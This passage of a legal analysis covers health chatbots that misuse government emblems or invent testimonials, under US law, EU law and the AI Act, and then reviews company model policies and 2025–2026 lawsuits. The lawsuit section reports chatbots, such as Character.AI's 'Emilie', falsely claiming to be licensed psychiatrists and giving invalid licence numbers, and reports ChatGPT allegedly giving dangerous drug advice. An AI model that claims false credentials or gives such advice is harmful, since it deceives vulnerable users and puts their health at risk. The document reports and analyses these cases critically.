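Suppose a private company sells a health chatbot to consumers in the United States and the EU. The chatbot gives accurate answers, but it displays a health ministry's emblem without permission (in the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services emblem). It also quotes Anna, an invented nurse, who says the app helped her look after her own family. The table starts with these facts and then changes one at a time.

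| Facts | Emblem | Nurse's testimonial | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Illegal in both places | Illegal in both places | Probably doesn't apply, because accurate answers are unlikely to cause significant harm |
| The ministry gives permission | Legal if the company keeps to the terms | Still illegal | Probably doesn't apply |
| The nurse is real and her story is true | Still illegal | Legal, though the company may have to disclose that it paid her | Probably doesn't apply |
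| The answers are often wrong | Still illegal | Still illegal | May apply if the deception leads people into serious harm |

The ministry's permission is a defence only for the uses it agreed to. If the ministry let the company use the emblem beside a link to official vaccination pages, the company could not use it to suggest that the ministry had checked every answer. The EU Directive explicitly covers a company that claims approval without complying with the terms of that approval, and the FTC could treat the suggestion as a false claim of endorsement.

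If a chatbot writes new advice and signs it with a real nurse's name, users will think a licensed nurse is advising them. That would probably violate California's AB 489, even if the nurse had agreed to it.

The rules on emblems and testimonials prohibit false claims about the source, even when the chatbot's answers are accurate. Accuracy matters a great deal under the AI Act, because wrong answers can lead to significant harm. Suppose a user with chest pain stays at home because a chatbot says that Anna, an invented patient, had the same pain and recovered without treatment. The false story could count as a deceptive technique, and a missed heart attack is clearly significant harm. The regulator would still have to show that the story influenced the user's decision.

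If the ministry has given permission and the nurse is real, but the answers are often wrong, the special rules on emblems and testimonials do not apply, because every claim about the source is true. Article 5(1)(a) would apply only if the company used some other manipulative or deceptive technique. A regulator could still argue that the emblem implied accuracy the company knew it could not deliver. Otherwise, an injured user would have to rely on negligence or product liability law. This gap matters because a genuine emblem on an unreliable chatbot may mislead people as much as a stolen emblem on a good one.

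The rules on impersonation also offer little help when a government's own chatbot gives wrong answers, since the government isn't pretending to be anyone else. The AI Act covers public authorities, but its ban applies to them, as to others, only when all five conditions are met.

### Company rules for models and deployers

AI companies have two kinds of rules of their own, those that describe how a model should behave and those that set conditions for the deployers who use it.

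OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should not, by default, mislead users by stating falsehoods or deliberately leaving out something important. A deployer may give the model a persona, including a human-like one. On medical questions, the model should provide useful information and briefly note its limits without giving advice that requires a licence.

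Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its model Claude should behave. Claude should basically never deceive the people it talks to, even with true statements that create a false impression. A deployer may give it another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It must not manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. Under the constitution, role-play set up by the user does not count as lying. Claude could therefore play a nurse in a user's story, but it should not invent a nurse as evidence for its medical advice.

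These documents guide training, but models don't always behave as their developers intend. A model also receives only part of what the user sees, so it may not detect a copied emblem on the web page around its answers. If the deployer's hidden instructions describe Anna as a member of staff, the model usually can't check whether she exists.

AI companies' usage policies are meant to govern deployers. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people, or to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits impersonation. It also requires deployers that offer consumers advice in high-risk fields such as healthcare to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose that they used AI.

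A deployer accepts these policies as part of its contract with the AI company, which can suspend the deployer's access for breaking them. A user who has been misled normally has no rights under that contract. Enforcement also depends on the AI company noticing the violation, and a copied emblem on a deployer's website would not appear in the text the company's model processes.

### Lawsuits and investigations

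Most of the known disputes concern chatbots that claimed to be health professionals. In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups asked federal and state regulators to investigate Character.AI, a website where people create and talk to fictional characters, and Meta's similar AI Studio. The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) describes "therapist" characters that claimed to be licensed and promised confidentiality. The federation says some gave made-up licence numbers.

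The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI that year, partly over whether they had marketed chatbots as health professionals. Character.AI replied that it tells users its characters are fictional and adds further warnings to characters with titles such as "doctor", according to eWeek's *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'*.

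Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Britain and Pennsylvania, then gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

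The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and wants a court to stop it. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the state does not have to show that Emilie injured anyone. Character.AI declined to comment on the case but told Bloomberg Law (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*) that its characters are for entertainment and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

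The disclaimer is Character.AI's best argument, since people who know they are reading fiction are not deceived by it. But Emilie contradicted the disclaimer when the investigator asked directly about her licence. Users may also overlook a standing notice, as many of Greussing and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that characters on other companies' platforms (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked for them. In some cases the journalist had written the description that made the character a doctor. A court might treat those cases differently from ones where a ready-made psychiatrist appears in a search.

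A Florida mother alleged in a lawsuit that a Character.AI chatbot had posed as a psychotherapist and romantic partner to her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide. According to Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist*, in early 2026 the company settled several wrongful-death suits involving young users. The settlements left open whether a chatbot's claim to be a therapist is enough to make its owner liable.

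Several suits against OpenAI in 2026 also concern medical advice, but the central complaint is about what ChatGPT advised, and not about a false title:

- The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued in May. They allege that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mixture of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
- A man who nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor but later dropped that warning, played down his symptoms and suggested specific drugs. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that he accuses the company of negligence and practising medicine without a licence.
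- The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

If courts accept that giving such advice can itself be unlicensed practice, a company could be liable even if its chatbot does not display an emblem, claim a title or invent a nurse. None of these cases involves a copied government emblem or an invented peer who does not claim a licence.
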